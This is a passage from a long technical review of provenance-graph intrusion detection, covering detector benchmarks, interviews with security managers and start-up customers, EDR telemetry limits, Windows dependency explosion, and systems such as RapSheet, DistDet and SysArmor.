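Their main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

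The researchers first staged attacks on two clean test machines, one running Windows and one running Linux. A company would want to train a detector once and use it everywhere, so they also trained the detectors on one machine and tested them on the other. The averages here are calculated from the AUCs they published for each detector.

| Training data | Test machine | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
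| Same Windows test machine | Windows | 86.7% |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows | 59.9% |
| Linux test machine | Windows | 48.6% |
| Same Linux test machine | Linux | 50.6% |
| Windows test machine | Linux | 64.2% |

Moving detectors to another host cut their average AUC by 26.77 percentage points, and moving them from Linux to Windows cut it by 38.03. The second figure covers only one direction, though Xiao and colleagues presented it as the effect of changing platforms. Detectors trained on Windows did better on Linux than those trained on Linux, which did no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues thought that the Windows data was more varied and that detectors therefore learned more from it about normal activity.

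The drop between hosts also has more than one possible cause. The clean machine's training data covered little more than the system starting up, so almost anything an attacker did looked strange. The real user, like the attacker, downloaded files and connected to websites. Training on real activity made the task harder, but a company would have to do it.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise an unmanageable number of alarms, because harmless items vastly outnumber malicious ones. In the first test in the table, Kairos had an AUC of 94% and found 42 of the 44 malicious nodes, but it also flagged 2,821 harmless ones.

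Xiao and colleagues then tested the detectors on two real attacks. In one, intruders guessed a weak database password and used the server to mine cryptocurrency. They disguised their program as part of the database and encoded their commands to hide what the commands did. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information since before recording began, so the detectors' training data included the attack as normal activity.

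The average AUC was 61.06% for the mining attack and 57.36% for the theft. NodLink, which closely analyzes the wording of commands, scored over 92% on both. Without NodLink, the averages fall to about 53% and 48%, about the same as guessing.

NodLink succeeded but raised many false alarms. On one server in the mining attack, it flagged 39,830 harmless processes. However, each run of a program appears as a separate node, and when Xiao and colleagues grouped repeated runs, they reduced the false alarms to 321 distinct items. An analyst could check that many, but not every day for thousands of servers.

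AUC can also understate a detector's usefulness. Orthrus found almost none of the mining attack's 31,729 malicious nodes, but it averaged only about 18 alarms per run, and half were correct. One correct alarm can be enough to start an investigation. But Orthrus was not dependable, because in a separate count for the same attack it found nothing malicious.

To measure false alarms when no attack was under way, Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one day's activity from a Windows machine whose file names, commands and network addresses changed daily, then tested them on the following week's activity. Magic, Flash and NodLink each flagged more than 23% of harmless items, while Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%. About half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash came from activity that had appeared in training but was rare. In one case, a standard Windows process ran over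 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and every script set off an alarm.

Xiao and colleagues reduced NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10% by grouping similar processes and treating large groups as harmless. This could hide an attack that runs the same program many times, because its processes also form a large group. In the mining attack, each malicious item that NodLink flagged corresponded to about 244 nodes.

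The study covers only one company, its data is private, and its test of changing activity used a single machine. The researchers also did not tune the detectors for the new data, a fault Bilot and colleagues had criticised in earlier comparisons, and tuning might have raised the scores. Even so, the results agree with those from the DARPA data once the labels are strict, and they come from the kind of customer that would have to buy such a system.

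These tests date from 2025 and 2026, so they cannot have deterred an organisation that was considering provenance in 2015 or 2020. The published results looked excellent at that time, but an organisation that ran its own trial could have discovered the false alarms.

### Detecting an attack and explaining it

The tests give good reason to think that automatic detection on provenance graphs is immature. They provide much less evidence about whether the graphs help people investigate an attack first detected by other means, such as an antivirus program, a simple rule or a customer's complaint. An investigator can trace backward and forward from the initial alert without a model to tell normal activity from abnormal.

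Xiao and colleagues, for example, found attacks with hand-written rules, then worked through the alerts manually to establish what the attackers had done. For the mining attack, they could describe the whole sequence from the weak password to the program's attempts to copy itself. For the theft, they could not tell how the intruder had got in because the recording had started too late, which supports the argument for continuous capture.

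A detector's output can also be a poor starting point for an investigation. On one DARPA dataset, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct, but Guerra and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged well under 1% of the malicious processes. That might be enough to raise an alarm, but an analyst would still have to search for the rest of the attack, most obviously in the graph.

Some detectors now try to do this automatically. Orthrus follows dependencies outward from the nodes it flags and produces a short summary of the attack. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues reported in *ORTHRUS* (2025) that this cut the number of nodes an analyst had to inspect by several orders of magnitude. However, the comparison was with other provenance-based detectors, which had created much of that work.

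The evidence that graphs help investigators is plausible but indirect. TRACE's records let skilled teams reconstruct many staged attacks, but no team attempted the same attacks with ordinary logs. Security managers' preference for provenance-based EDR is also encouraging, but it doesn't show how well investigators perform with it. A direct test would give the same attacks to two groups of investigators, one with a complete graph and one with the partial record of a normal EDR product, and compare how long they took and what they missed. None of these studies did this, so a buyer has little basis for deciding whether the complete graph justifies storing tens of times as much data.

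## Interviews with security managers and potential customers

Two groups have asked the people who choose security software why their organisations hesitate to adopt provenance capture. Researchers did so in 2023 for *Are we there yet?*, which combined interviews, a questionnaire, a survey of papers and measurements. The founders of a start-up talked more informally with hundreds of potential customers and published their findings in 2026. Both groups asked only about provenance graphs in security products, not other uses of whole-system capture.

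### Ten managers

*Are we there yet?* reports on half-hour video interviews with ten managers. Five worked for organisations that use EDR: ByteDance, Meituan, Peking University, the delivery company S.F. Express and the equipment maker FiberHome. The other five worked for companies that sell it: Tencent Security, Trend Micro, Sangfor, Rising and NSFOCUS. The ten managers had about ten years' experience on average, and all knew about provenance analysis.

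All ten interviewees considered provenance-based EDR more effective than ordinary EDR, mainly because its results are easier to understand. Ordinary EDR raises separate alarms, and an analyst has to work out which ones belong together. In one real attack, an intruder took over a Windows web server, ran a malicious program, gained extra privileges, scanned the internal network and cleared the logs. The provenance graph linked the alarms to one another and led back to the web server.

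ByteDance's head of server security said that the team started from an alarm and built a limited graph around it for a person to check, which made investigations much more efficient. Managers at ByteDance and Tencent said that a novice could learn to read most graphs in 7 to 14 days.

The study's introduction reports that two of the ten teams had adopted provenance-based EDR, while its tables list four. The two are ByteDance and Meituan, which used it to protect their own machines. The tables also include Tencent Security and Trend Micro, which were developing it as a product.

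The study does not report which events any of the four companies recorded, so it is not evidence of whole-system capture in daily use.

The unanimous preference also calls for some caution. The interviewers asked directly whether provenance-based EDR was more effective, and they belonged to a group that had spent years designing such systems. Six of the managers neither used nor developed provenance-based EDR, so their answers reflect interest more than experience.

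### The limits they set

The managers named seven factors that influenced their choice of product. To get more precise limits for the most important ones, the researchers sent a questionnaire to over 100 security professionals. Forty-eight completed it. The researchers discarded 11 replies because the person had finished in under 100 seconds or more than half the answers were "I don't know". For each factor, they took the most popular answer among the remaining 37 as the industry's limit.

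| Factor | Range in the interviews | Limit from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead on the monitored computer | 1–10% | Under 3% |
| Memory on the monitored computer | 50–250 MB | Under 100 MB |
| Server memory per monitored computer | 10–50 MB | Under 20 MB |
| Nodes in the graph for each alarm | 10–100 | Under 50 |
| Alarms per computer per day | 0.001–0.1 | Under 0.1 |

Eight of the ten managers ranked the burden on monitored computers first, while the managers at ByteDance and Sangfor ranked the number of alarms first. Only the four who used or developed provenance-based EDR mentioned the size of the provenance graph, presumably because the others had not yet read one.

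The exact limits are less reliable than they look. The 3% figure refers to how much of a computer's processor the sensor could use, not how much it could slow other programs. A sensor that uses 3% of a mostly idle processor may slow nothing. Also, 3% and 100 MB were the upper ends of the lowest options in the questionnaire. People naturally choose the smallest burden when they give up nothing by doing so, and the questionnaire did not ask what burden they would accept in exchange for a better record of an attack.

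Users wanted fewer alarms than vendors considered acceptable. The four users who gave a figure wanted at most 0.001 to 0.02 alarms per computer per day, while the four vendors who gave one accepted 0.05 to 0.1. The questionnaire's limit of 0.1 matches the most lenient vendors and would mean 100 alarms a day for a company with 1,000 computers. ByteDance and Meituan, the two users with experience of provenance-based EDR, wanted no more than one a day for that many computers.

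All five vendors called storage an optional factor, meaning they could accept a system that exceeded their preferred limit. Among the users, only Peking University's manager mentioned it. But these managers were used to EDR products, which record far less than a whole-system collector. The interviewers did not ask whether they would store several gigabytes per computer per day, so their answers don't show that storage would be unimportant for a complete graph.

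### Why accuracy rarely decided the matter

Only the managers at Meituan and Peking University counted accuracy among their deciding factors, and both ranked it last. The others thought it important but expected vendors to fix mistakes by updating rules or models. They were also used to false alarms, which seven of the ten named as a weakness of existing products.

From these conversations, the researchers reconstructed how a manager chooses a product:

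overall cost = expected loss from attacks + operating cost

Operating cost covers computing and the work of checking alarms and investigating attacks, and a manager can estimate it from a trial. Expected loss is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many attacks will get through or how much damage each will do. The manager therefore uses a trial to check whether the product detects enough attacks. If it does, the manager treats expected loss as fixed and compares products on operating cost alone.

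Suppose two products pass the trial, one costing $200,000 a year to run and the other $300,000. The more expensive one would reduce losses by an average of $150,000 a year, because its fuller record lets investigators stop attacks sooner, so it would save $50,000 a year overall. But a manager who cannot observe the reduction in losses sees only the extra $100,000 in running costs and chooses the less expensive product.

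This puts whole-system capture at a particular disadvantage, because it imposes costs on every computer from the first day, while the value of answering unforeseen questions is hard to estimate. A manager following this reasoning could reject it even if it were worth the money. However, the formula is the researchers' account of what managers told them, and no company supplied purchase records.

The managers also said that almost all existing provenance-based systems detected enough attacks to pass. This is hard to reconcile with what Bilot and colleagues later found, that leading detectors were not viable for practical deployment. One possible explanation is that a short trial with a few known attacks is an easy test.

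### How existing systems compared with the limits

The researchers next surveyed 20 papers on provenance-based security systems, published from 2017 to 2022. Nineteen did not measure the burden on monitored computers because they used somebody else's collector. None reported the number of alarms per computer per day. Eight gave enough information to calculate server memory per computer, which ranged from 30 MB for RAPID to about 4,200 MB for ShadeWatcher, all above the 20 MB limit.

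So most researchers had not measured what managers cared about most. This had changed little by August 2026, when Houssel and colleagues found that detection studies still largely assumed the collector recorded events faithfully and completely.

To fill the gap, the researchers tested three collectors on eight physical and virtual machines. These are the increases in the time that the web server Nginx took to handle a request:

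| Machine | Linux Audit | Sysdig | LTTng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, 1 processor core | 821.1% | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Physical, 1 core | 597.3% | 70.2% | 24.8% |
| Physical, 32 cores | 34.8% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Virtual, 32 cores | 10.9% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Average of all eight machines | 226.3% | 29.1% | 14.7% |

On the smallest virtual machine, Linux Audit made each request take about nine times as long. All three collectors use a single core, so on a single-core machine they have to share it with the web server.

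The researchers concluded that no existing collector met the 3% limit. The averages for Nginx support this, but LTTng met the limit on the largest virtual machine. It also averaged under 2% for a set of Python programs, encryption and file compression, which all make few system calls relative to their running time. A company whose computers mostly do such work could have met the limit in 2023.

The tests may understate the overhead of a complete record. The collectors wrote to memory, which is faster than writing to a disk or network. The researchers also did not report how many events each collector dropped, and dropping events can make a collector look fast.

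Memory on the monitored computer was a smaller problem. Linux Audit used about 66 MB on every machine and LTTng at most 80 MB. Sysdig reserves memory for each core, so it stayed within the 100 MB limit on small machines but used 286 MB on those with 32 cores.

The researchers also ran three detection systems on records from more than 300 computers belonging to a security firm's customers:

| | Limit | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
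|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory per computer | 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |
| Nodes per alarm | 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Alarms per computer per day | 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |

ProvDetector produced small, readable graphs, but a company with 1,000 computers would have received 56,300 of them a day. UNICORN almost met the limit for alarms, but each alarm was a whole graph that the analyst had to search for the attack. HOLMES missed all three limits. The researchers had to rebuild HOLMES and ProvDetector from published descriptions, so the original versions might have done somewhat better.

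An EDR product had already thinned out the records behind these results. On the much fuller record from DARPA's TRACE host, HOLMES needed about 9,600 MB of memory for that one computer, and ProvDetector ran out. Complete capture would therefore have made the memory problem far worse.

Sangfor's manager said the vendor had already tried to detect attacks with provenance graphs for a customer with 1,200 computers. Each computer's graph needed 800 MB of server memory, and the server ran out after 40 computers, or 32 GB. At that rate, all 1,200 would need 960 GB, compared with 24 GB at the questionnaire's limit. The manager still hoped to find a workable method.

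This is the study's best evidence of why a company did not adopt provenance analysis, because it comes from an actual trial. But the trial failed because the detection software held large graphs in memory, so it is little evidence of the overhead of recording the events or keeping them on disk for later investigation.

### A cheaper design that customers tried

Sangfor also employed one of the study's researchers. The lead researcher, Feng Dong, had a Sangfor affiliation on a related paper from the same year. *DISTDET* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a system designed to avoid the costs that had put managers off.

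DistDet runs mostly on the monitored computer. Its sensor first learns which programs normally start, which files they change and where they connect. When something new happens, the sensor sends the server a small graph of the process responsible and its ancestors and descendants. The full event log stays on the computer, and an investigator can request it.

In a trial on 1,130 computers, DistDet increased the sensor's processor use by about 1.2 percentage points and its memory use by 5.5 MB. A test version then ran for over six months on more than 22,000 computers at over 50 customers, including hospitals, shops and financial firms. It raised about 4,400 alarms a day, or 0.2 per computer. Five or six full-time staff could check them all, and they found over 900 attacks. Dong and colleagues reported that the customers' other EDR products had flagged only a quarter of these attacks.

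Customers will therefore accept provenance analysis if it is cheap enough. But DistDet reduced its costs partly by recording less. The events it lists include creating, changing, renaming and deleting files, but not reading them, so in the worked example it would miss the read of prices.csv that links the report to the web server.

The trial also casts doubt on the limits from the questionnaire. Before the researchers added DistDet, the EDR sensor used an average of 5.6% of the processor, nearly twice the 3% limit that respondents gave. Unless the 5.6% refers to a single core, the company was tolerating more overhead than managers in the industry said they would accept.

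Dong and colleagues argued that sending everything to a central server would exceed most companies' security budgets. Yet for the trial, they put the hardware and network cost of running UNICORN that way at $3.40 per computer, or $3,842 for all 1,130. DistDet cost 6 cents per computer. The saving is large as a percentage, but few companies would abandon a useful security system over $3.40 per computer.

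This is partly due to the small amount of data, about 105 MB per computer per day. The TRACE host produced 5.6 GB a day. At the disk prices Dong and colleagues used, storing two weeks of that data would cost about $8, and storing a year of it would cost about $200. A short history would still be cheap, but a long one for thousands of computers would not. The estimate also leaves out staff, who probably cost much more than the equipment. Each of DistDet's operators handled 800 alarms a day, and at that rate ProvDetector's 56,300 alarms would occupy about 70 people.

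Other follow-up work was smaller. Several of the same researchers designed NodLink to detect attacks as they happen with limited computing resources, and *NODLINK* (2023) reports a successful test in a production environment. In *SYSARMOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined NodLink with ordinary detection rules and tried the result on one computer for one week at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security.

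The system detected a staged three-day attack on the first day. But its final graph of the attack had 201 nodes, four times the limit security professionals had chosen. The ordinary rules raised 38,588 alerts in the week. The institute's analysts told Li and colleagues that false alarms increased whenever the computer's main work changed. They also wanted more help deciding what to do after an alarm.

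### Hundreds of possible customers

Adam Bates, who had helped to build LPM, and Akul Goyal founded Provenance Security to sell investigation software based on provenance graphs. They joined a US National Science Foundation training programme in which academics test a business idea by interviewing possible customers before investing much in a product. Their February 2026 paper, *Lessons Learned through Customer Discovery in a Provenance-based Security Start-Up*, summarises hundreds of these interviews.

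They spoke to chief information security officers, managers, analysts and engineers from finance, healthcare, technology and government, mostly at security conferences. They describe the results as anecdotal and do not say how many people held each opinion. They also have a product to sell. According to University of Illinois Research Park's *Provenance Security* page, the company's technology can "dramatically reduce costs" by removing false alarms. This commercial interest makes their discouraging findings more credible than their conclusion that provenance has tremendous potential.

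Many customers did not have the problem the product was meant to solve. Goyal and Bates expected to meet analysts overwhelmed by alarms, but many handled only 5 to 10 a week. An engineer at a medical start-up said that a team with more than one alert per 1,000 devices had set up its software badly. This is similar to the limit ByteDance and Meituan had given, though the engineer did not specify a period.

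These teams had few alarms because they, or the contractors who ran their security, had switched off the rules that raised too many. Switching off rules can hide real attacks, but it also removes the daily annoyance that might persuade someone to buy a better system. Some well-staffed teams kept noisy rules for attacks that would be especially damaging.

Analysts also spent little time tracing attacks. Most followed a playbook, a fixed list of searches for deciding whether an alert was real, and many worked under contracts that set a deadline for closing each alert. An analyst at an airline said the slowest cases were those where the team had to wait for the device's owner to reply. A provenance graph might shorten the search but would not reduce this wait.

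Academic papers often justify provenance with the example of a patient, highly skilled intruder. Most of the teams worried more about ransomware and attacks that flood a service with traffic. Smaller organisations doubted a skilled intruder would bother with them, while larger ones lacked the staff to search their networks for one. The head of detection at one very large company believed almost every company of that size had an undiscovered attacker inside.

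### What customers thought they already had

When Goyal and Bates explained their product, customers often replied that they already had something like it. The closest match was the process tree, a common feature of EDR products that shows which process started which. In the worked example, a process tree would show that the shell had started both the downloader and the report program, but not that prices.csv had passed from one to the other, so nobody could use it to trace the report back to the web server.

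Another was user and entity behaviour analytics, which groups alerts that share a user, device or process within a certain period. If both programs in the example raised alerts, the software would probably group them because the same user had run them that morning. But it might add an unrelated alert about the same user, or miss a related one on another computer.

Goyal and Bates treat these replies as misunderstandings, and technically they are right, but the customers may still have judged the value of provenance sensibly. If analysts rarely follow data from one file to another, they gain little from the links that a process tree leaves out. One engineer said the overhead of provenance would be hard to justify if rules for grouping alerts gave similar results. Goyal and Bates concede that few studies have compared provenance directly with commercial products, so they had little evidence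 to answer this objection.

Goyal and Bates also state that, to their knowledge, no commercial security tool offers true provenance analysis. That seems to contradict the 2023 interviews, in which Tencent Security and Trend Micro said they were developing provenance-based EDR. Goyal and Bates may have missed products sold mainly in China, or used a stricter definition. They count only analysis based on how information flows between processes and files, and an EDR product can link alarms without recording all of that flow.

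More recently, customers have begun to ask how provenance compares with AI. The head of investigations at one technology company already used AI to examine every alert and describe what the attacker had done. Goyal and Bates point out that such a tool can invent details, while a provenance graph links alerts predictably. However, dependency explosion shows that these links can still be false.

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could make provenance analysis a routine part of incident response by interpreting complex graphs, identifying the likely path of an attack and explaining the evidence. If that worked, customers would no longer need staff who could read the graphs, but they would still have to collect the data, which they resisted even more firmly.

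### No new collectors

Goyal and Bates found that security organisations considered a new collector an unacceptable disruption and a security risk. A start-up therefore has to work with the records customers already collect. This objection is the most important result of the interviews for whole-system capture, because it would rule out even a collector with no measurable overhead.

The existing records are a poor substitute. Carbon Black's EDR product, for example, records a change to any file as one kind of event, with a field for the type of access. CrowdStrike's has 58 specialised event types, including separate ones for writing a program and writing a PDF, so software that builds a graph must translate each vendor's format. Translation can't recover the individual reads and writes that all these products leave out to save computing power and storage.

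Many computers have no sensor, often because the security team lacks permission to install one. Analysts fill the gaps with login records, network captures and logs from cloud services. Customers most wanted a single view that combined all of these, which a collector that records one machine in great detail does not provide.

Customers also objected to storing the graph. They kept their logs in tables, and some organisations had petabytes of them. Goyal and Bates estimated that building complete graphs from these logs would double the storage required. In 2023, vendors had called storage optional, but they were comparing EDR products with each other, while the American start-up was proposing that customers store a second copy of all their log data.

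Goyal and Bates do not identify who controls the budget for such a purchase or separate the answers of security chiefs from those of analysts. Their account of missing sensors suggests a conflict of incentives. The security team would benefit from a fuller record, but the computers are often controlled by another department, whose work would be slowed. Vendors also have a reason to collect less. According to Dong and colleagues, companies such as CrowdStrike receive customers' data on public cloud servers, where data transfer is a major part of the total cost.

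### A demonstration for analysts

Goyal and Bates later showed analysts a working demonstration. It contained several weeks of simulated activity on several machines, including an attack, and displayed a provenance graph for each group of related alerts.

Analysts found the graphs too complicated. They wanted events ordered from left to right by time, but this made the graphs so wide that people had to keep scrolling. Versioning made this problem worse by adding more nodes. The head of investigations at a university said that junior analysts would not understand the low-level events. Others asked for the few steps that mattered in the attack.

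The managers interviewed in 2023 were much more positive about how easy the graphs were to read. But they were talking about concise graphs and staff with a week or two of training, while these analysts were seeing detailed graphs for the first time. Both reactions suggest that most of a graph has to be removed before it is useful to an analyst.

Many analysts preferred not to use a graph at all. They were used to searching, filtering and combining tables, and one said this was faster than examining a graph. Barnstorf had reached a similar conclusion for scientists in Göttingen and built a viewer that used tables.

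Goyal and Bates advise researchers to compare provenance with the tools companies already use, and to include common attacks such as ransomware. Since a process tree is part of a provenance graph, they suggest testing a system with only the process tree and then with the whole graph, to measure how much the additional links help. They also recommend developing methods that work on existing tables and tolerate missing events, and doing more research on how analysts think and what they need to see.

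The proposed comparison would give buyers evidence they have lacked. The rest of the advice is about how to use incomplete records well. That may be the right strategy for a start-up, but if it succeeds, companies will have even less reason to install a complete collector.

### The people nobody interviewed

Nine of the ten managers interviewed in 2023 worked for Chinese organisations, and the tenth worked for Trend Micro, which is based in Japan. Goyal and Bates recruited many of their contacts at conferences in the United States. Both groups strongly resisted extra burdens on their computers, so the resistance is less likely to be peculiar to one country's market.

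But everyone in both groups worked in security. Neither study included scientists, auditors, or the general system administrators who would have to keep a collector running. A scientist who wants to reproduce a result doesn't need a limit on daily alarms, and an auditor might consider years of storage essential.

Upkeep may be missing from the managers' seven factors because a company that buys EDR expects the vendor to keep the sensor working when the operating system changes. With a research collector, the company's own administrators would have had to do that work. CamFlow's developers considered upkeep one of the main reasons that earlier systems had failed.

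## What organisations deployed instead

If customers will not install another collector, they have to work with the records their EDR products already make. These records are useful evidence of what organisations will pay to record, because a vendor that collects unnecessary events slows its customers' computers and raises its own costs. But the evidence is indirect, since vendors choose which events to record and customers buy the products mainly for their alarms.

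### How a sensor chooses events

According to VMware's guide to Carbon Black EDR, the product's sensor records when a program creates or deletes a file and when it first writes to a file after opening it, so a program that writes a file in 1,000 pieces produces one write record. On Windows, the sensor records changes to system settings but not when programs read them, and it omits some contact between processes that is normal for the operating system. Administrators can also turn off whole categories of event to improve performance.

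This selection suits rule-based alarms. For example, *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) gives a rule that raises an alarm when a program connects to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote control of a computer. The rule needs only one record of the connection and nothing about the data that followed. Such rules check whether something happened, and rarely how often or in what order, so recording the other 999 writes would add overhead without changing any alarm.

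By default, Trend Micro's Linux sensor records process starts, network connections and new files, which covers five of the six events in the price report example. A provenance graph also needs file opens, which the sensor records only if the customer turns on a setting called "hypersensitive mode". Without that setting, it would miss the report program opening prices.csv, the one event that links the report to the web server. Trend Micro requires the same setting on Windows. Yet the 2023 interview study listed Trend Micro among four firms using or developing provenance-based EDR.

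Some products record more. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint data collection* lists file reads among the Windows events its product collects, and Outflank's *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux* reports that nearly all EDR products for those systems record file access. Neither source shows whether a sensor records every read or only some.

Microsoft is testing a feature that lets customers choose extra events to collect, such as all access to the files of a financial application. Microsoft's *Custom data collection* recommends it for investigations and compliance "without the cost and noise of collecting all events". Each rule stops after 75,000 events per computer in 24 hours according to that page, or 25,000 according to Microsoft's instructions for creating rules. DARPA's TRACE host produced 6.5 million events a day, so a rule that matched everything on it would reach even the higher limit in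 about 17 minutes. Customers also pay to store the extra events.

### How a missing write creates a false link

*How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) examines how this selection affects a provenance graph. The researchers, who received some of their funding from VMware, used Carbon Black Cloud, a product related to the one in VMware's guide. They report that its records show that a process accessed a file, but omit the individual reads and writes and the end of each access.

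They illustrated the effect with two processes and two files:

| Step | What happens | In the EDR record? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process 1 opens file A | Yes |
| 2 | Process 1 writes to file A | No |
| 3 | Process 1 opens file B | Yes |
| 4 | Process 1 reads file B | No |
| 5 | Process 2 opens file A | Yes |
| 6 | Process 2 reads file A | No |

In the complete record, process 2 depends on process 1, which wrote file A, but not on file B, because process 1 wrote to A before reading B.

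The EDR record contains only steps 1, 3 and 5. Judging by this record, process 1 could have written to file A at any time after step 1, including after it read file B. Anyone tracing process 2 backward therefore has to include file B, although nothing from B reached process 2. The order of events would normally rule out this link, but the sensor did not record when the write happened.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving each link a time span. The span runs from when the process opens the file until the process exits, or indefinitely if the record contains no exit. A browser left open for a week therefore stays linked to each file from the time it opened that file. They settled on spans after trying a single time for each link on an earlier dataset, where forward traces usually worked but backward traces failed.

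Carbon Black's records may be a little better than this suggests. Its *Endpoint Event Schema 1.2.0* (2025) includes a field for the time of a network connection's last packet and a sample record that marks the last write to a file. Where the sensor supplies these details, software could end the span earlier.

They may also be worse. Liu and colleagues state that the rebuilt graph contains false links but never omits a real one. That requires the sensor to record files that a program opens only to read. In their example, both processes open every file for reading and writing, though the report program would only need to read prices.csv. Carbon Black's schema describes its file events as modifications, and VMware's guide to the sibling product mentions no record of a file that a program only reads. Carbon Black's *Event Search Fields API for Enterprise EDR* lists a code for opening a file to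 read, but that doesn't prove the sensor uses it.

Despite this possible gap, Liu and colleagues traced a staged attack from beginning to end. They suspected Carbon Black was a realistic best case, because CrowdStrike's product did not appear to record reads at all.

### Why Windows is harder

The staged attack took place during three weeks in spring 2024. Four graduate students did their normal work on Windows computers connected to a Linux file server and a Windows login server. Another student broke into all six machines in turn, following a published simulation of the Carbanak hacking group. For each machine, the researchers traced forward from the attacker's entry and backward from the results of the attack, then kept only what appeared in both.

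| Machine | Nodes in the attack graph | Nodes after filtering | Reduction in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux server | 33 | Not filtered | – |
| Windows server | 3,173 | 248 | 92.5% |
| Windows workstation 1 | 6,597 | 159 | 97.6% |
| Windows workstation 2 | 5,755 | 130 | 97.8% |
| Windows workstation 3 | 24,124 | 527 | 97.6% |
| Windows workstation 4 | 6,083 | 436 | 91.1% |

Much of the difference comes from how Windows is built. A Linux program gets most of what it needs directly from the kernel, which does not appear as a node in the graph. On Windows, service programs outside the kernel do many of the same jobs. A request to one of these services looks like communication between two processes, so anything the service later sends to another program appears to depend on that request. This is dependency explosion, and it occurs in services that almost every other program uses. One Windows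 service process had links to over 1,900 other processes, compared with 507 for the most connected process on the Linux server.

Settings add more clutter on Windows, which keeps them in a shared database called the registry, where looking one up can count as an event. Linux programs mostly hold their settings in memory. The most connected Windows process had touched over 290,000 files and registry entries, while the highest figure on Linux was under 8,000.

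Liu and colleagues filtered the Windows graphs in four ways:

- They ignored 80 services after checking by hand that one program's requests could not affect another's. The Windows antivirus scanner, which contacts every process, was one of them.
- For services that do pass data on, such as the file explorer, they followed only links that occurred within two seconds of each other.
- They merged files and registry entries with similar names and locations.
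- They removed files and registry entries that only one process had touched.

Every step of the attack remained connected. However, the researchers had chosen the two-second limit to suit their own data, so it might break traces elsewhere. The last filter is also unsuitable for some uses of provenance. In a forward trace from the tampered prices, it would remove report.pdf, because only the report program had touched it. Even the smallest filtered Windows graph had 130 nodes, more than twice the 50-node limit per alarm that security professionals chose in 2023.

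The hundredfold gap between the two servers may exaggerate the effect of Windows, because there was only one server of each kind and the two did different jobs. According to VMware's guide, Carbon Black EDR does not report contact between processes on Linux. If Carbon Black Cloud has the same limitation, some of the missing nodes are due to the sensor. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in DARPA's data, which came from other collectors, so the sensor probably does not explain the whole gap.

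Researchers who worked on Linux had little reason to notice any of this. PASS, Hi-Fi, LPM, CamFlow and eAudit all ran on Linux, but Liu and colleagues cite May 2025 figures that put Windows on 70% of workstations and Linux on 4%. A company could not have installed any of the five on most of its office computers. Tracing methods that gave a readable graph on Linux could also produce thousands of nodes on Windows. The focus on Linux does less to explain the lack of adoption on servers, where Linux is much more common.

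### Adding provenance to EDR

In 2020, Hassan and colleagues presented RapSheet, a system that used provenance to organise the alarms from Symantec's EDR product. They collected a week of records from 34 computers at Symantec, most of which a product development team was using for ordinary work, and staged attacks on three of the computers. The EDR product raised 58,096 alarms, of which 1,104 (1.9%) came from the attacks.

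RapSheet grouped alarms that the provenance graph linked to the same starting point. This produced 681 groups, of which five were real attacks. It then scored each group by how closely its alarms followed the usual order of an attack, from breaking in to stealing data. Each alarm received up to 15 points:

alarm score = 2 × severity + likelihood of success

Severity and likelihood each ranged from 1 to 5. RapSheet found the longest series of alarms in the expected order and multiplied their scores. Three alarms that each scored 9 would give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 if they were in order, but 9 × 9 = 81 if one was out of order.

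A threshold that kept all five attacks removed 97.8% of the false groups, leaving about 15. An analyst would have had about 20 groups to check instead of 58,096 separate alarms. However, the researchers set the threshold knowing which groups were real attacks, which a company would not know.

Hassan and colleagues also read the manuals of five leading EDR products and found that all of them stored a few days of events and deleted the oldest to make room. Symantec's product gave each computer 1 GB by default, enough for a couple of days or perhaps a week.

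To save space, RapSheet deleted a file from the graph if no alarm involved it or appeared in its history. It did the same for processes that had ended. This removed 63% of edges on average, so the same space could cover about 2.7 times as long. But nothing in the price report example would raise an alarm. RapSheet would eventually delete prices.csv, both programs and report.pdf from the graph, so nobody could later find out where a doubtful figure came from.

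RapSheet was a prototype that analysed stored records after the event. Hassan and colleagues had to collect messages between Windows processes separately because the EDR product did not supply them, and without them the graph fell into disconnected pieces. Recording these messages on Windows can also add so many false links that a trace becomes hard to follow. Contact between processes was a main cause of the huge graphs that Liu and colleagues found.

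SysArmor, from 2026, analysed events as they arrived. Li and colleagues said they tested it in a real-world enterprise environment, but this was the one-week test on a single computer described earlier. SysArmor used Linux Audit, so the institute did not have to install a new collector in the kernel. Linux Audit produced about 30 million records during the week, which SysArmor condensed into 8.2 million events. This step was slower than any other part of the system, including the machine-learning detector.

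Li and colleagues estimated that one server could monitor more than 150 computers. They based this on replaying one computer's events at about 9,000 a second, compared with a normal rate of 57, and did not test the server with 150 computers. They also did not say how many of the alerts from ordinary rules belonged to the staged attack, so the trial doesn't show how much work the rules wasted on false alarms.

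Even SysArmor, which researchers built to bring provenance into EDR, is a detector that keeps only a short history of the machine. It stores raw records for three days, translated events for seven and alarms for thirty. That was long enough for a staged attack lasting three days, but if an intruder went unnoticed for a month, the events from the break-in would already be gone.

### Monitoring tools built on eBPF

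Organisations that run Linux servers can also use open-source monitoring tools. Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon use eBPF to record system calls and other kernel events, and all three still have active maintainers. Falco, created by the company Sysdig, checks a similar stream of events against rules.

Administrators use Sysdig to see what a machine is doing and can save the activity to a file for later study. Tracee looks for suspicious behaviour, and Tetragon can filter events inside the kernel and stop a process that breaks a policy. One SysArmor rule, written in Falco's format, raises an alarm when a program starts from a temporary folder, where attackers often put their software. Falco can check such an event against a rule as soon as it happens, without needing a history of every file.

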